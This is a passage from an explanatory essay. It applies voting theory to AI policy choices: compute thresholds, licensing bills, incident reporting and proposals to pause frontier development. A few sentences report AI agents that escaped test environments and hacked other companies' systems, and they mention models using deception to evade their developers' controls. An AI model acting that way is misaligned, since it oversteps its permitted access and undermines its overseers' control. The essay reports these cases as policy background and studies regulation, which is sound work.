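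California's figure has no such exceptions. It includes the computing a developer uses for fine-tuning and other later changes to a model, and the heavier duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same two tests, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the starting date. An earlier version of New York's law also required that training had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). At the federal level, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶ operations as the main threshold for reporting to the government.

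Choosing the number is partly a matter of judgment. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidelines had put the lower threshold at 10²², a tenth of the final figure. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that Commission experts drew on eight reference models, a small sample for setting a threshold.

### How well training compute tracks risk

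The Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one available, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. One example in the guidelines is a model that fills in missing parts of images. It would probably not count as general-purpose even if training it took 10²⁴ operations, because it can do only one kind of task.

The opposite error, missing a dangerous model, is more worrying. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists three developments that undermine the threshold: more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so a small model can acquire some of a large model's abilities without repeating its training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can add a lot of ability for relatively little computing. California's law counts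 that computing, but it still misses a dangerous model if the total stays below 10²⁶ operations.

Training totals also leave out inference-time computing, the operations a model uses when it answers questions. A user can let a model reason for longer, or take many answers and keep the most frequent one, as in the mathematics tests described earlier. Two systems with the same training total can therefore differ in what they can do, and none of the figures in the table would reflect that difference.

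LexisNexis also mentions developer-focused governance, which would place duties on companies instead of individual models. This could cover everything a large developer builds, including efficient models below the threshold, but it could miss a small company that distils a dangerous model. The revenue test in California and New York is only a partial version of this approach, because it applies only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also requires lawmakers to choose a second number on a scale, in this case $500 million in revenue.

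In July 2026, the EU's AI Act still set its compute threshold at 10²⁵. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year and lowered the priority of work on systemic-risk criteria.

### The right number moves

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California will review its definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and from 2028 New York's regulator will recommend any updates. A vote on the right threshold can therefore have a correct answer only for a particular date.

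It also needs a stated purpose, because the right number can rise over time for one purpose and fall for another. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the 10²⁵ figure is meant to capture the most advanced models. If the largest training runs keep growing, a threshold with that purpose has to rise. But if the purpose is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as developers learn to produce that ability with less computing. If the computing required halved every year, the right threshold would fall from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ in about three years and four months. California's legislature warned in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

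### Any menu rounds

Even with a fixed date and purpose, a ballot on thresholds can list only some of the possible numbers. Suppose it offers the five powers of ten from 10²³ to 10²⁷. If the best threshold is 3 × 10²⁵, the ballot omits it, and the nearest option is 10²⁵. The options become almost exhaustive if each stands for a range, so that "10²⁵" means anything from about 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, but the government would still have to pick a number within the winning range.

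Offering more options over the same range lets voters choose one closer to their preferred number, but it makes plurality rule much less reliable. Suppose the correct threshold is 10²⁵ and voters' preferred numbers form a bell curve around it on a scale of powers of ten, with about two thirds within a factor of ten. Each voter chooses the nearest option. With five options, each ten times the last, plurality rule needs about 120 voters to have a 95% chance of selecting the correct one. With nine options over the same range it needs about 2,800, and with 17 options about 81,000.

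This is because a bell curve is nearly flat at its peak. Halving the distance between options halves each option's share of the vote and cuts the curve's drop from the peak to the next option to about a quarter. The gap in probability therefore falls to about an eighth. In the earlier formula, the smaller gap multiplies the number of voters needed by 64 and the smaller shares halve that, so the number rises by a factor of 32. Chierichetti and Kleinberg found the same fifth-power growth for options that differ by small, even steps.

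### Degrees of correctness

Neighbouring thresholds are the hardest options on this ballot to tell apart, but mistaking one for another also matters least because they are nearly equally good. List and Goodin's theorem counts every wrong option as an equal failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graded standard, which assigns a value, V(a, s), to each option a given the true state of the world s. This standard rates a voting method by the expected value of its result, which is the average of the values weighted by how likely each result is.

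In the following example, 10²⁵ is correct and the values are invented.

| Threshold | Probability that a voter chooses it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 10% | 60 |
| 10²⁴ | 22% | 90 |
| 10²⁵ | 24% | 100 |
| 10²⁶ | 26% | 90 |
| 10²⁷ | 18% | 60 |

Voters are slightly more likely to choose 10²⁶ than the correct option, 10²⁵, so the premise of the plurality theorem fails. By the earlier formula, 10²⁶ beats 10²⁵ about 95% of the time with 3,400 voters, and almost always in a national vote. If only the correct option counts, a national vote is worse than picking one voter at random, because the random voter is right 24% of the time and the national vote almost never is. Under the graded standard, the national vote is better, because it almost always produces a result worth 90, while the random voter's choice has an expected value of 84.

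Whether the near miss is acceptable depends on how much each threshold is worth. A threshold that is too high may let a dangerous model through, which could be far worse than burdening a few harmless ones. If 10²⁶ were worth 50 and 10²⁷ were worth 10, the random voter's expected value would be about 65, and the plurality winner would again be worth less than that.

Plurality rule also doesn't always choose an option close to the correct one. Suppose 24% of voters chose each of the three middle thresholds and the other 28% chose 10²⁷. The most extreme option would win, even though 72% of voters were within one step of the correct value, because those voters split their votes among the middle thresholds, as voters can between two equally good licensing schemes.

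### The median vote

All these calculations use plurality rule, which treats the thresholds as five unrelated options. We can use their order by lining up the votes from the lowest threshold to the highest and taking the middle one, the median. In the main example, 32% of votes are for 10²⁴ or less and 56% are for 10²⁵ or less, so the median vote is for 10²⁵. This is the correct option, which came second under plurality rule.

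Duncan Black also published a procedural argument for the median in 1948. Suppose that, of any two thresholds on the same side of her favourite, each voter prefers the closer one. The median option, 10²⁵, then beats 10²⁶ by 56 to 44, because everyone who chose 10²⁵ or less votes for it. It beats 10²⁴ by 68 to 32, and more distant options by wider margins. So it is the pairwise winner, and first choices alone are enough to find it. Plurality rule has a special claim on single-choice ballots only among methods that treat all options alike, and the median is not one of them because it uses the options' order.

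Another method is to average the votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the average of many independent estimates converges to the truth if each estimate is correct in expectation. But the result depends on how officials calculate the average. Averaging the exponents gives 10²⁵·², or about 1.6 × 10²⁵. Averaging the thresholds themselves gives about 2 × 10²⁶, because the 18% of votes for 10²⁷ account for most of the total. The median is 10²⁵ either way. The median also gives voters less reason to exaggerate, since someone who thinks 10²⁶ is right cannot raise it further by choosing 10²⁷.

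### Morreau's theorem

*Democracy without Enlightenment* (Morreau 2020) presents a jury theorem for medians. The theorem concerns grades such as "good", "fair" and "bad", but the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to any finite, ordered list of options, including thresholds. Suppose voters choose independently, and each has the same probability c of choosing the correct option, o of choosing one that is too high and u of choosing one that is too low. A voter's *bias* is the absolute difference between o and u. If the bias is smaller than c, the median of an odd number of votes is more likely to be correct the more voters there are, and this probability approaches 1.

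In the example, o is 0.26 + 0.18 = 0.44 and u is 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.32. The bias is 0.12, which is half of c, so the condition holds.

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, o − u is smaller than c exactly when o is below one half, and u − o is smaller than c exactly when u is below one half. The condition therefore holds when a voter's chance of overshooting and chance of undershooting are each below one half. The median is too high only if more than half of the voters overshoot, and too low only if more than half undershoot. By the law of large numbers, both are almost impossible in a large electorate that meets the condition.

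| Voters | Probability that the median is 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 51 | 0.80 |
| 101 | 0.89 |
| 501 | above 0.99 |

With 51 voters, nearly all wrong results are one step away from the correct threshold, so the expected value is about 98 out of 100.

The theorem requires very little competence if overshooting and undershooting roughly balance. Voters who choose the correct threshold only 2% of the time, overshoot 49.5% of the time and undershoot 48.5% of the time still meet its condition, though they need about 27,000 votes for a 95% chance of success. Adding options also increases the number of voters needed much less under the median than under plurality rule. On the bell curve described earlier, the median needs about 22 voters for five options, 95 for nine and 380 for 17. The number roughly quadruples at each step, whereas under plurality rule it grows by a factor of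 24 to 29.

Using the median also makes the disjunction problem milder. If officials merged 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ into "above 10²⁵" and voters kept their opinions, the merged option would win under plurality rule with 44%, but the median would still be 10²⁵. Officials could also split the higher thresholds into a dozen versions without moving the median, because the median depends only on how many votes lie on each side of it.

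### Where the median fails

Bias is the main danger. If a misleading report persuaded more than about 11% of voters, drawn equally from all sides, to choose 10²⁶, more than half of all voters would choose too high a threshold and the median would move to 10²⁶. A report favouring 10²⁷ would have to persuade about 39% to move the median to 10²⁷. The median therefore limits how far a minority can move the result, but a shared error can still make it wrong.

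Morreau's theorem requires the bias to be small whichever threshold is correct, so checking the condition only for 10²⁵ is also not enough. The requirement is hard to meet at the ends of the scale. If 10²⁷ is correct and is the highest option, every error is too low, and the bias is smaller than c only if c is above one half, the same competence that Condorcet required. Officials could reduce the problem by listing numbers well beyond any that might be correct, provided voters did not take the longer list as a hint about which number is correct.

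On a very fine scale, almost any bias is too much, because c shrinks as the number of options grows while the bias stays about the same. Suppose voters in the main example could name any number, and the 24% who chose 10²⁵ spread their answers evenly over its range. The median would be about 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is strictly wrong but less than twice the correct value. The graded standard suits this case better than the all-or-nothing one.

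The median also needs a single scale. Pauses, licences and audits have no natural order, so their "middle" would depend on how officials listed them. A compute threshold combined with a revenue test involves two scales. If one voter wants 10²⁴ operations and $1 billion, another wants 10²⁵ and no revenue test, and a third wants 10²⁶ and $500 million, the two medians are 10²⁵ and $500 million, a combination that none of them chose.

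Morreau's original use of grades offers a way around the lack of a natural order. Each voter grades every option, and the option with the highest median grade wins. He shows that this can work even when most voters would choose the wrong option. In an invented case, policy A deserves "fair" and policy B deserves "poor":

| Voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fair | Good |
| 40% | Very poor | Poor |
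| 20% | Fair | Poor |

In this example, 80% of voters think B is better, so B would easily win a two-way vote. But the median grades, "fair" for A and "poor" for B, are both correct, because one group misjudges only B and another misjudges only A.

This works only if the words mean the same thing to everyone. *The wisdom of collective grading* discusses this requirement, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki call a "common language" of grades. If the harsh graders in the second row use "poor" for what others call "good", their two grades may show only that they prefer B, and A would win only because voters use the words differently. Numbers of operations avoid this problem, since 10²⁵ means the same to every voter who understands it.

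### A threshold as a filter

A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes 10²⁵ as an initial threshold, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with other measures of capability. On this view, the threshold selects models for closer attention, and the right number depends on what happens to the models selected. The Act supports this view because it places some duties on providers of all general-purpose models, which the Commission identifies partly by the 10²³ figure, and others only on providers of models with systemic risk.

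The right threshold can depend on the duty it triggers. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is 0.1% at 10²⁴ operations, 1% at 10²⁵ and 10% at 10²⁶, and that imposing a duty on a dangerous model prevents $1 billion of harm. A reporting duty that costs $1 million per model is worth imposing if the chance of danger is above 0.1%, so its threshold should be 10²⁴. A licence that costs $100 million is worth requiring only if the chance is above 10%, so its threshold should be 10²⁶. The tenfold difference between the EU and California thresholds therefore doesn't show that either is wrong.

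The filter view also explains why a threshold slightly off the best number may do less harm in the EU. If the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and a developer can contest the label for a harmless one above it, officials can correct some of the errors that a badly placed threshold causes. California's definition doesn't allow such corrections until the legislature changes it, so the value of a threshold there should fall faster as it moves away from the best number.

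There may still be a correct threshold once the duties are fixed, but the ballot has to state those duties. Suppose the correct threshold is 10²⁴ for a reporting duty and 10²⁶ for licences. If 60% of voters have reporting in mind, 40% have licences in mind, and all of them choose correctly, both the plurality winner and the median are 10²⁴. If the government then requires licences above 10²⁴, the threshold is a hundred times too low.

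## Licensing and other instruments that can be combined

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but not what their developers must do. A single law can require licences, audits and incident reports, and also make developers liable for damage. A ballot that asks voters to pick just one of these therefore offers options that are not exclusive. Officials can fix this by making each option a complete package of measures, but the number of packages grows quickly, and the vote then needs more voters to be as reliable.

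### What the bills in Congress would require

Licensing changes what happens when officials do nothing. Under a licensing rule, a developer cannot release a model until an agency approves it. If the agency can only block models, the developer can release one unless the agency objects.

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim and colleagues compare it with its two competitors:

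| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Control over releases | Developers need approval first | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block dangerous models |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

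All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act draft includes binding federal safety standards, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, and would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would start after 18 months, but the emergency halting orders would be available almost at once.

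Whether the SAFE AI Act draft counts as licensing is debatable. Government evaluators would test each model before the developer used it, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. A developer might notice little difference between this and a licence, except when the Secretary failed to act.

A licence can also cover a tester instead of a model, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the Commerce Department would set standards of technical skill and independence for verification organisations. The very largest developers would then have to choose and hire a licensed organisation and let it see how they operate. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the new regulator would have 180 days to write the rules for these licences.

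### Duties that developers already have

State laws rely on other instruments. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a plan for finding and managing severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

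Published frameworks are the least controversial of these instruments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around them, after a period when OpenAI openly argued for licensing.

Even a duty to report incidents comes in several versions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws of California and New York with a federal draft. The state definitions of a critical incident refer to actual harm, such as death or property loss, and also cover models that use deception to evade their developers' controls. The federal draft required no actual harm and did not cover deception. The July FRONTIER Act covers deception again and lists unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as a separate type of incident.

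The federal government has begun to approve model releases without a licensing law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI released it widely in July 2026, after the Trump administration agreed. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect make this practice law. They also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

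All of this changes what an option such as "no new law" means. A voter who chose it in 2023 was choosing almost no rules for frontier models. A voter who chooses it in December 2026 is choosing to keep state reporting duties, upcoming audits in Illinois and informal federal approval of some releases.

### The case for licensing

Licensing takes effect before a model can do damage outside the company, while liability and incident reports mostly follow the damage. That may be too late if the damage is very large or the developer has published the weights, since nobody can recall every copy.

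The sponsors of the federal bills also argue that companies should not supervise themselves. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves. He recommended independent monitors inside AI companies, and the MONITOR Act came three months later. Jacobs points to models that escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems while their developers were writing their own rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

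These arguments support some outside control, and audits with a power to block releases would satisfy most of them. The argument for licensing in particular is about what should happen to a model when officials haven't yet made a decision. If officials are slow or overworked, a licensing rule delays harmless models, while a blocking power lets dangerous ones through. Which mistake is worse depends partly on how common dangerous models are.

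Regulators could be overworked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a requirement to assess models before release is only as strong as the capacity of the agency in charge, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing.

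### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Licensing is an obvious target for this criticism because the cost of a licence can keep competitors out. A $50 million approval process is a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a company with $100 million.

In *AI leaders beg* (2026), the news outlet Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the accusation about a plan by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing, government power to block risky training and a waiting period between models. A company's support for such rules is poor evidence for or against them. A developer might ask for licensing because it fears what its models could do, or because it fears new competitors.

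Capture can also produce a law that is too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He thought it read like a victory for the company's business interests and arguably made dangerous releases harder to prevent than they already were. His complaint is nearly the reverse of Sacks's, since Hashim wanted the company to accept tighter control.

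How serious the problem is depends on the bill. The July FRONTIER Act required outside verification only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, so it would hardly have kept small companies out. But those developers could choose their own verifier, and a verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would not depend on the company for their income, although they might hope to work for it later.

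A voter therefore can't judge "licensing" without knowing who pays the testers and which developers are exempt. The word on a ballot would cover both a well-designed scheme, which might be the correct option, and one captured by the industry, which might be worse than no licensing.

### A ballot that mixes parts with wholes

Suppose voters must choose one option from licensing, audits, reporting and liability. The SAFE AI Act draft contains a version of each, or something close to it, so a supporter of the draft could honestly choose any of the four.

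Suppose 55% of voters want all four instruments in one law, and the other 45% want only a reporting duty. If the first group's votes divide evenly among the four boxes, reporting wins with 58.75% and the other three instruments get 13.75% each. This result could easily be misread as showing that most voters want only reporting, even though 55% want all four instruments.

Listing packages of instruments as the options solves this. Four instruments, each either in or out, make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 packages, from "none" to "all four". These cover every combination, and no two can be adopted together because any two differ on at least one instrument. In the example, the package with all four instruments would win with 55%.

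The 16 packages cover every combination only if each instrument has a single version. If each instrument could be absent, weak or strong, there would be 81. A list of the three federal bills and "no new federal law" would have only four options, but it would leave out most combinations, such as the MONITOR Act's approval rule with the SAFE AI Act draft's government evaluators.

### The arithmetic of sixteen packages

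Suppose that exactly one of the 16 packages is correct, and that each voter has a 0.6 chance of being right about each instrument, regardless of whether they are right about the others. A voter's chance of choosing the correct package is then 0.6⁴, or about 0.13.

| Instruments a voter gets wrong | Number of such packages | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.058 |
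| 3 | 4 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.026 |

The correct package is the one that voters are most likely to choose, so List and Goodin's theorem applies even though 87% of voters choose a wrong package. Its probability of being chosen is 0.043 higher than that of each of its four strongest rivals. A 95% chance of beating all four allows a 1.25% risk of failure against each, so 2.24 replaces 1.645 in the earlier formula, which then gives about 580 voters.

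The same people could instead vote yes or no on each instrument separately, with a majority deciding each question. All four majorities would be right 95% of the time with about 120 voters. A voter who is right about only three instruments still casts three correct votes this way, whereas on the ballot of packages her one mistake would lead her to vote for a wrong package.

The difference grows with the number of instruments:

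| Instruments | Packages | Share choosing the correct package | Voters for 95%, ballot of packages | Voters for 95%, separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 36% | 160 | 90 |
| 4 | 16 | 13% | 580 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.6% | 16,500 | 160 |

At least on these assumptions, a national electorate is large enough for every row, but a legislature of 535 members, like the US Congress, would be slightly too small with four instruments. Few people could read a ballot with 1,024 options, and fewer could judge them.

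### When most voters are wrong about one instrument

Now suppose voters are right about liability with probability 0.45 and about each of the other three instruments with probability 0.6, as before. In a large vote, the correct package gets 9.7%, and the package that differs from it only on liability wins with 11.9%. With about 1,250 voters, that package beats the correct one 95% of the time.

Separate votes lead to the same wrong package, because a majority is wrong about liability. They also need fewer voters to do so, since 270 are enough for the majority on that question to be wrong 95% of the time. If a voter's judgments of different instruments are independent, the most popular package always contains the most popular answer to each question, so changing the ballot affects only how many voters it takes to reach a result.

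Real voters probably differ in how much they know. Suppose half of them are right about each of the first three instruments with probability 0.8 and about liability with probability 0.7. For the other half, the figures are 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.45, so separate votes still get liability wrong. But on a ballot of packages, the correct package now gets 18.6% of the vote and its nearest rival gets 10.2%.

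The ballot of packages does better here because well-informed voters tend to agree on one package, while less informed voters spread their votes across different ones. Separate votes lose this pattern because they count the answers to each question without tracking which answers came from the same voter. If a misleading report led the less informed voters to agree on one wrong package, separate votes could do better. The case for separate votes looked strong when every voter was equally competent, but it depends on how knowledge and mistakes are distributed among voters.

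### When one instrument depends on another

The arithmetic so far depends on voters being able to judge each instrument without knowing which others the government will adopt. The Institute for Security and Technology gives two reasons to doubt that they can. A requirement to test models before release does little if the agency has too few staff to run it. And without liability for severe harm, companies could ignore their other duties cheaply, and might do so.

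Suppose that voters decide separately on a licensing rule and on the money for staff to run it, and that 40% want both, 45% want neither, and 15% want the licence without new money. The licence passes with 55%, and the money fails with 40%. Developers would then need approval from an agency that lacked the staff to test their models, a combination that only 15% of voters wanted. Switzerland's separate votes on nuclear power in 1990 probably ended similarly, with the least popular combination, although that combination was a workable compromise.

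The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematicians Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker studied this problem in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1998). They showed that, with three yes-or-no questions, the winning combination can receive the fewest votes of all eight. A simple example needs only three voters:

| | Licence | Audits | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Yes | Yes | No |
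| Second voter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third voter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |

The government adopts all three instruments, a package that nobody chose. If each voter believes that two instruments give enough protection and a third only adds cost, they all think the result goes too far. In a group with three voters of each kind and a tenth who wants no instruments, each instrument passes by 6 to 4. The group adopts all three, although more voters wanted none than wanted all three.

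Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker also proved that their paradox generalises the circular majorities that Condorcet discovered. For example, suppose the groups of 35, 33 and 32 people in the earlier invented vote on policies A, B and C are asked whether A is better than B, whether B is better than C, and whether C is better than A. The first group answers yes, yes, no; the second no, yes, yes; and the third yes, no, yes. All three questions pass, with 67, 68 and 65 votes, but nobody with a consistent ranking could answer yes to all three.

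In a jury theorem, the paradox appears as a failure of competence. Suppose the correct package is licensing with audits and no liability, and voters choose it with probability 0.36 and each of the other two pairs with probability 0.32. In a separate vote on liability, 64% wrongly vote yes, so Condorcet's theorem predicts that the majority will be wrong. Every voter knows that exactly two instruments are best, but separate ballots give them no way to express this. If they vote on packages instead, the correct one would win 95% of the time with about 1,600 voters.

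Another remedy is to vote on one instrument at a time and announce each result before the next vote. In the three-voter example, the licence passes first and audits second. All three voters then know that two instruments are in place, so they reject liability. This avoids the package that nobody wanted, but whoever sets the order can decide which two instruments pass. If liability came first, it would pass and one of the others would fail.

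Legislatures often proceed this way, voting on amendments and then on the whole bill. The final vote lets members reject a bad combination, but it compares that combination only with existing law, so a poor package can pass because it is better than no change.

### Approval ballots and several correct options

Separate votes and ballots of packages both assume there is one correct answer. But several packages could be equally good, like the two licensing schemes in the earlier example, which got 30% each and lost to a worse policy with 40%.

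An approval ballot lets each voter mark as many options as she likes. If everyone who supports one of the two good schemes also marks the other, each gets 60% approval and the worse policy gets 40%. The good schemes no longer split the vote, and voters don't have to rank the options.

*Multi-Winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (2022), by Tahar Allouche, Jérôme Lang and Florian Yger, studies how to find several correct options from approval ballots. In a simple version of their approach, each voter approves any correct option with probability p and any wrong option with a lower probability q, independently for each option. With many voters, the share who approve each correct option will be close to p, and the share who approve each wrong option will be close to q.

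If exactly k options are known to be correct, the best guess is the k options with the most approvals. Suppose exactly two of five policies are correct, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.3. By the same kind of approximation as before, about 30 voters are enough for a 95% chance that those two get the most approvals.

If the number is unknown, officials need a cut-off. An option is more likely to be correct than wrong, assuming even odds beforehand, when its approval share is above

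ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) / ln(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p)))

This is the share at which the votes are equally probable whether the option is correct or wrong. It is about 45% for p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, and about 29% for more cautious voters with p = 0.4 and q = 0.2. In the second case, a rule requiring majority approval would reject every correct option, because each would get only about 40% approval.

The values of p and q are unknown for real voters. Allouche, Lang and Yger let these values differ from voter to voter and estimate them from the ballots, together with the set of correct options. They also assume that upper and lower limits on the number of correct options are known in advance. That is reasonable for labelling a photograph, where someone may know that it shows between two and four objects. Such limits are harder to set for the number of good AI policies on a menu.

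The assumption that voters judge each option independently is also doubtful. A voter who distrusts AI companies may approve every strict policy, and one who distrusts government may approve none of them. If such attitudes are common, counting approvals for two similar policies partly counts the same evidence twice.

Approval voting also has to apply to whole packages. Each of the three ballots in the table above approves two of the three instruments, so every instrument gets the same two-thirds approval. If the same voters could approve packages, all three might approve every package with exactly two instruments. Those three packages would have unanimous approval, and the government could adopt any one of them knowing that no voter thought it excessive.

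The instructions on the ballot matter too. In *Truth-Tracking via Approval Voting* (2022), Allouche, Lang and Yger considered questions with a single correct answer, where voters mark every option they think might be correct. A voter who marks one option is then probably surer than a voter who marks five, so the best rules give more weight to ballots with fewer marks. Such rules did better than a plain count of approvals on several image-labelling datasets. But if several policies could be good enough, a ballot with five marks may come from someone who has studied all five, in which case giving it less weight would be a mistake.

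## Pauses: options that depend on conditions

Proposals for pauses differ over what should stop, for how long and who has to take part. Whether any of them is a good policy depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as the results of tests on the next models and whether China would stop too.

### Five proposals

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the labs kept training. When the six months ended, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to other results, including hearings in Congress and a stricter draft of the EU's AI law.

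In October 2025, the institute launched a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 71,000 signatures. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want governments to prohibit its development until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

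The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked only for the means to slow down. Their reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among the signatories. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers. One of the law's five principles is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the company has also postponed training its next model from November to January and will wait longer if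 its safety work falls short.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the longest halt. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but people could keep using existing models. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

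| Proposal | What stops | How long | What starts it | What ends it | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Nothing further | The passage of time | All AI labs |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | No fixed length | Nothing further | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
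| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Not specified | A later decision | Not specified | An international effort with US support |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per model | Each significantly more capable model | The passage of time, unless an agency extends it | Frontier developers, by law |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Potentially decades | The treaty taking effect | A years-long record of solving safety problems, among other conditions | The US and China first, then nearly every country |

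In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked developers to agree on a pacing framework among themselves and to cooperate until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities (New York State Assembly, 2026). A pause can also follow an accident. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

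### Stop, or slow down?

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction, which is roughly what many experts estimate, is too high to accept. They would stop early because researchers have no reliable way to predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train its successors.

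They would also restrict some research, though they say doing so is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a little over four years of research would let a developer match a present-day run of 10²⁴ operations with 10²², the level below which their treaty requires no approval. A limit on computing alone would therefore not stay effective for decades.

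They say the treaty's drawbacks include lost benefits from AI, the end of the US lead, and new powers that a government could abuse. They think a race to superintelligence would also carry a greater risk of abuse of power, since it could leave ten people or fewer in control of the technology.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he ever came to believe that they couldn't. The benefits matter to him partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A long pause could mean many more such deaths.

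The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wrote of Amodei's first essay that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 would not be enough, because the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, he changed the slower speed from 50 km/h to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

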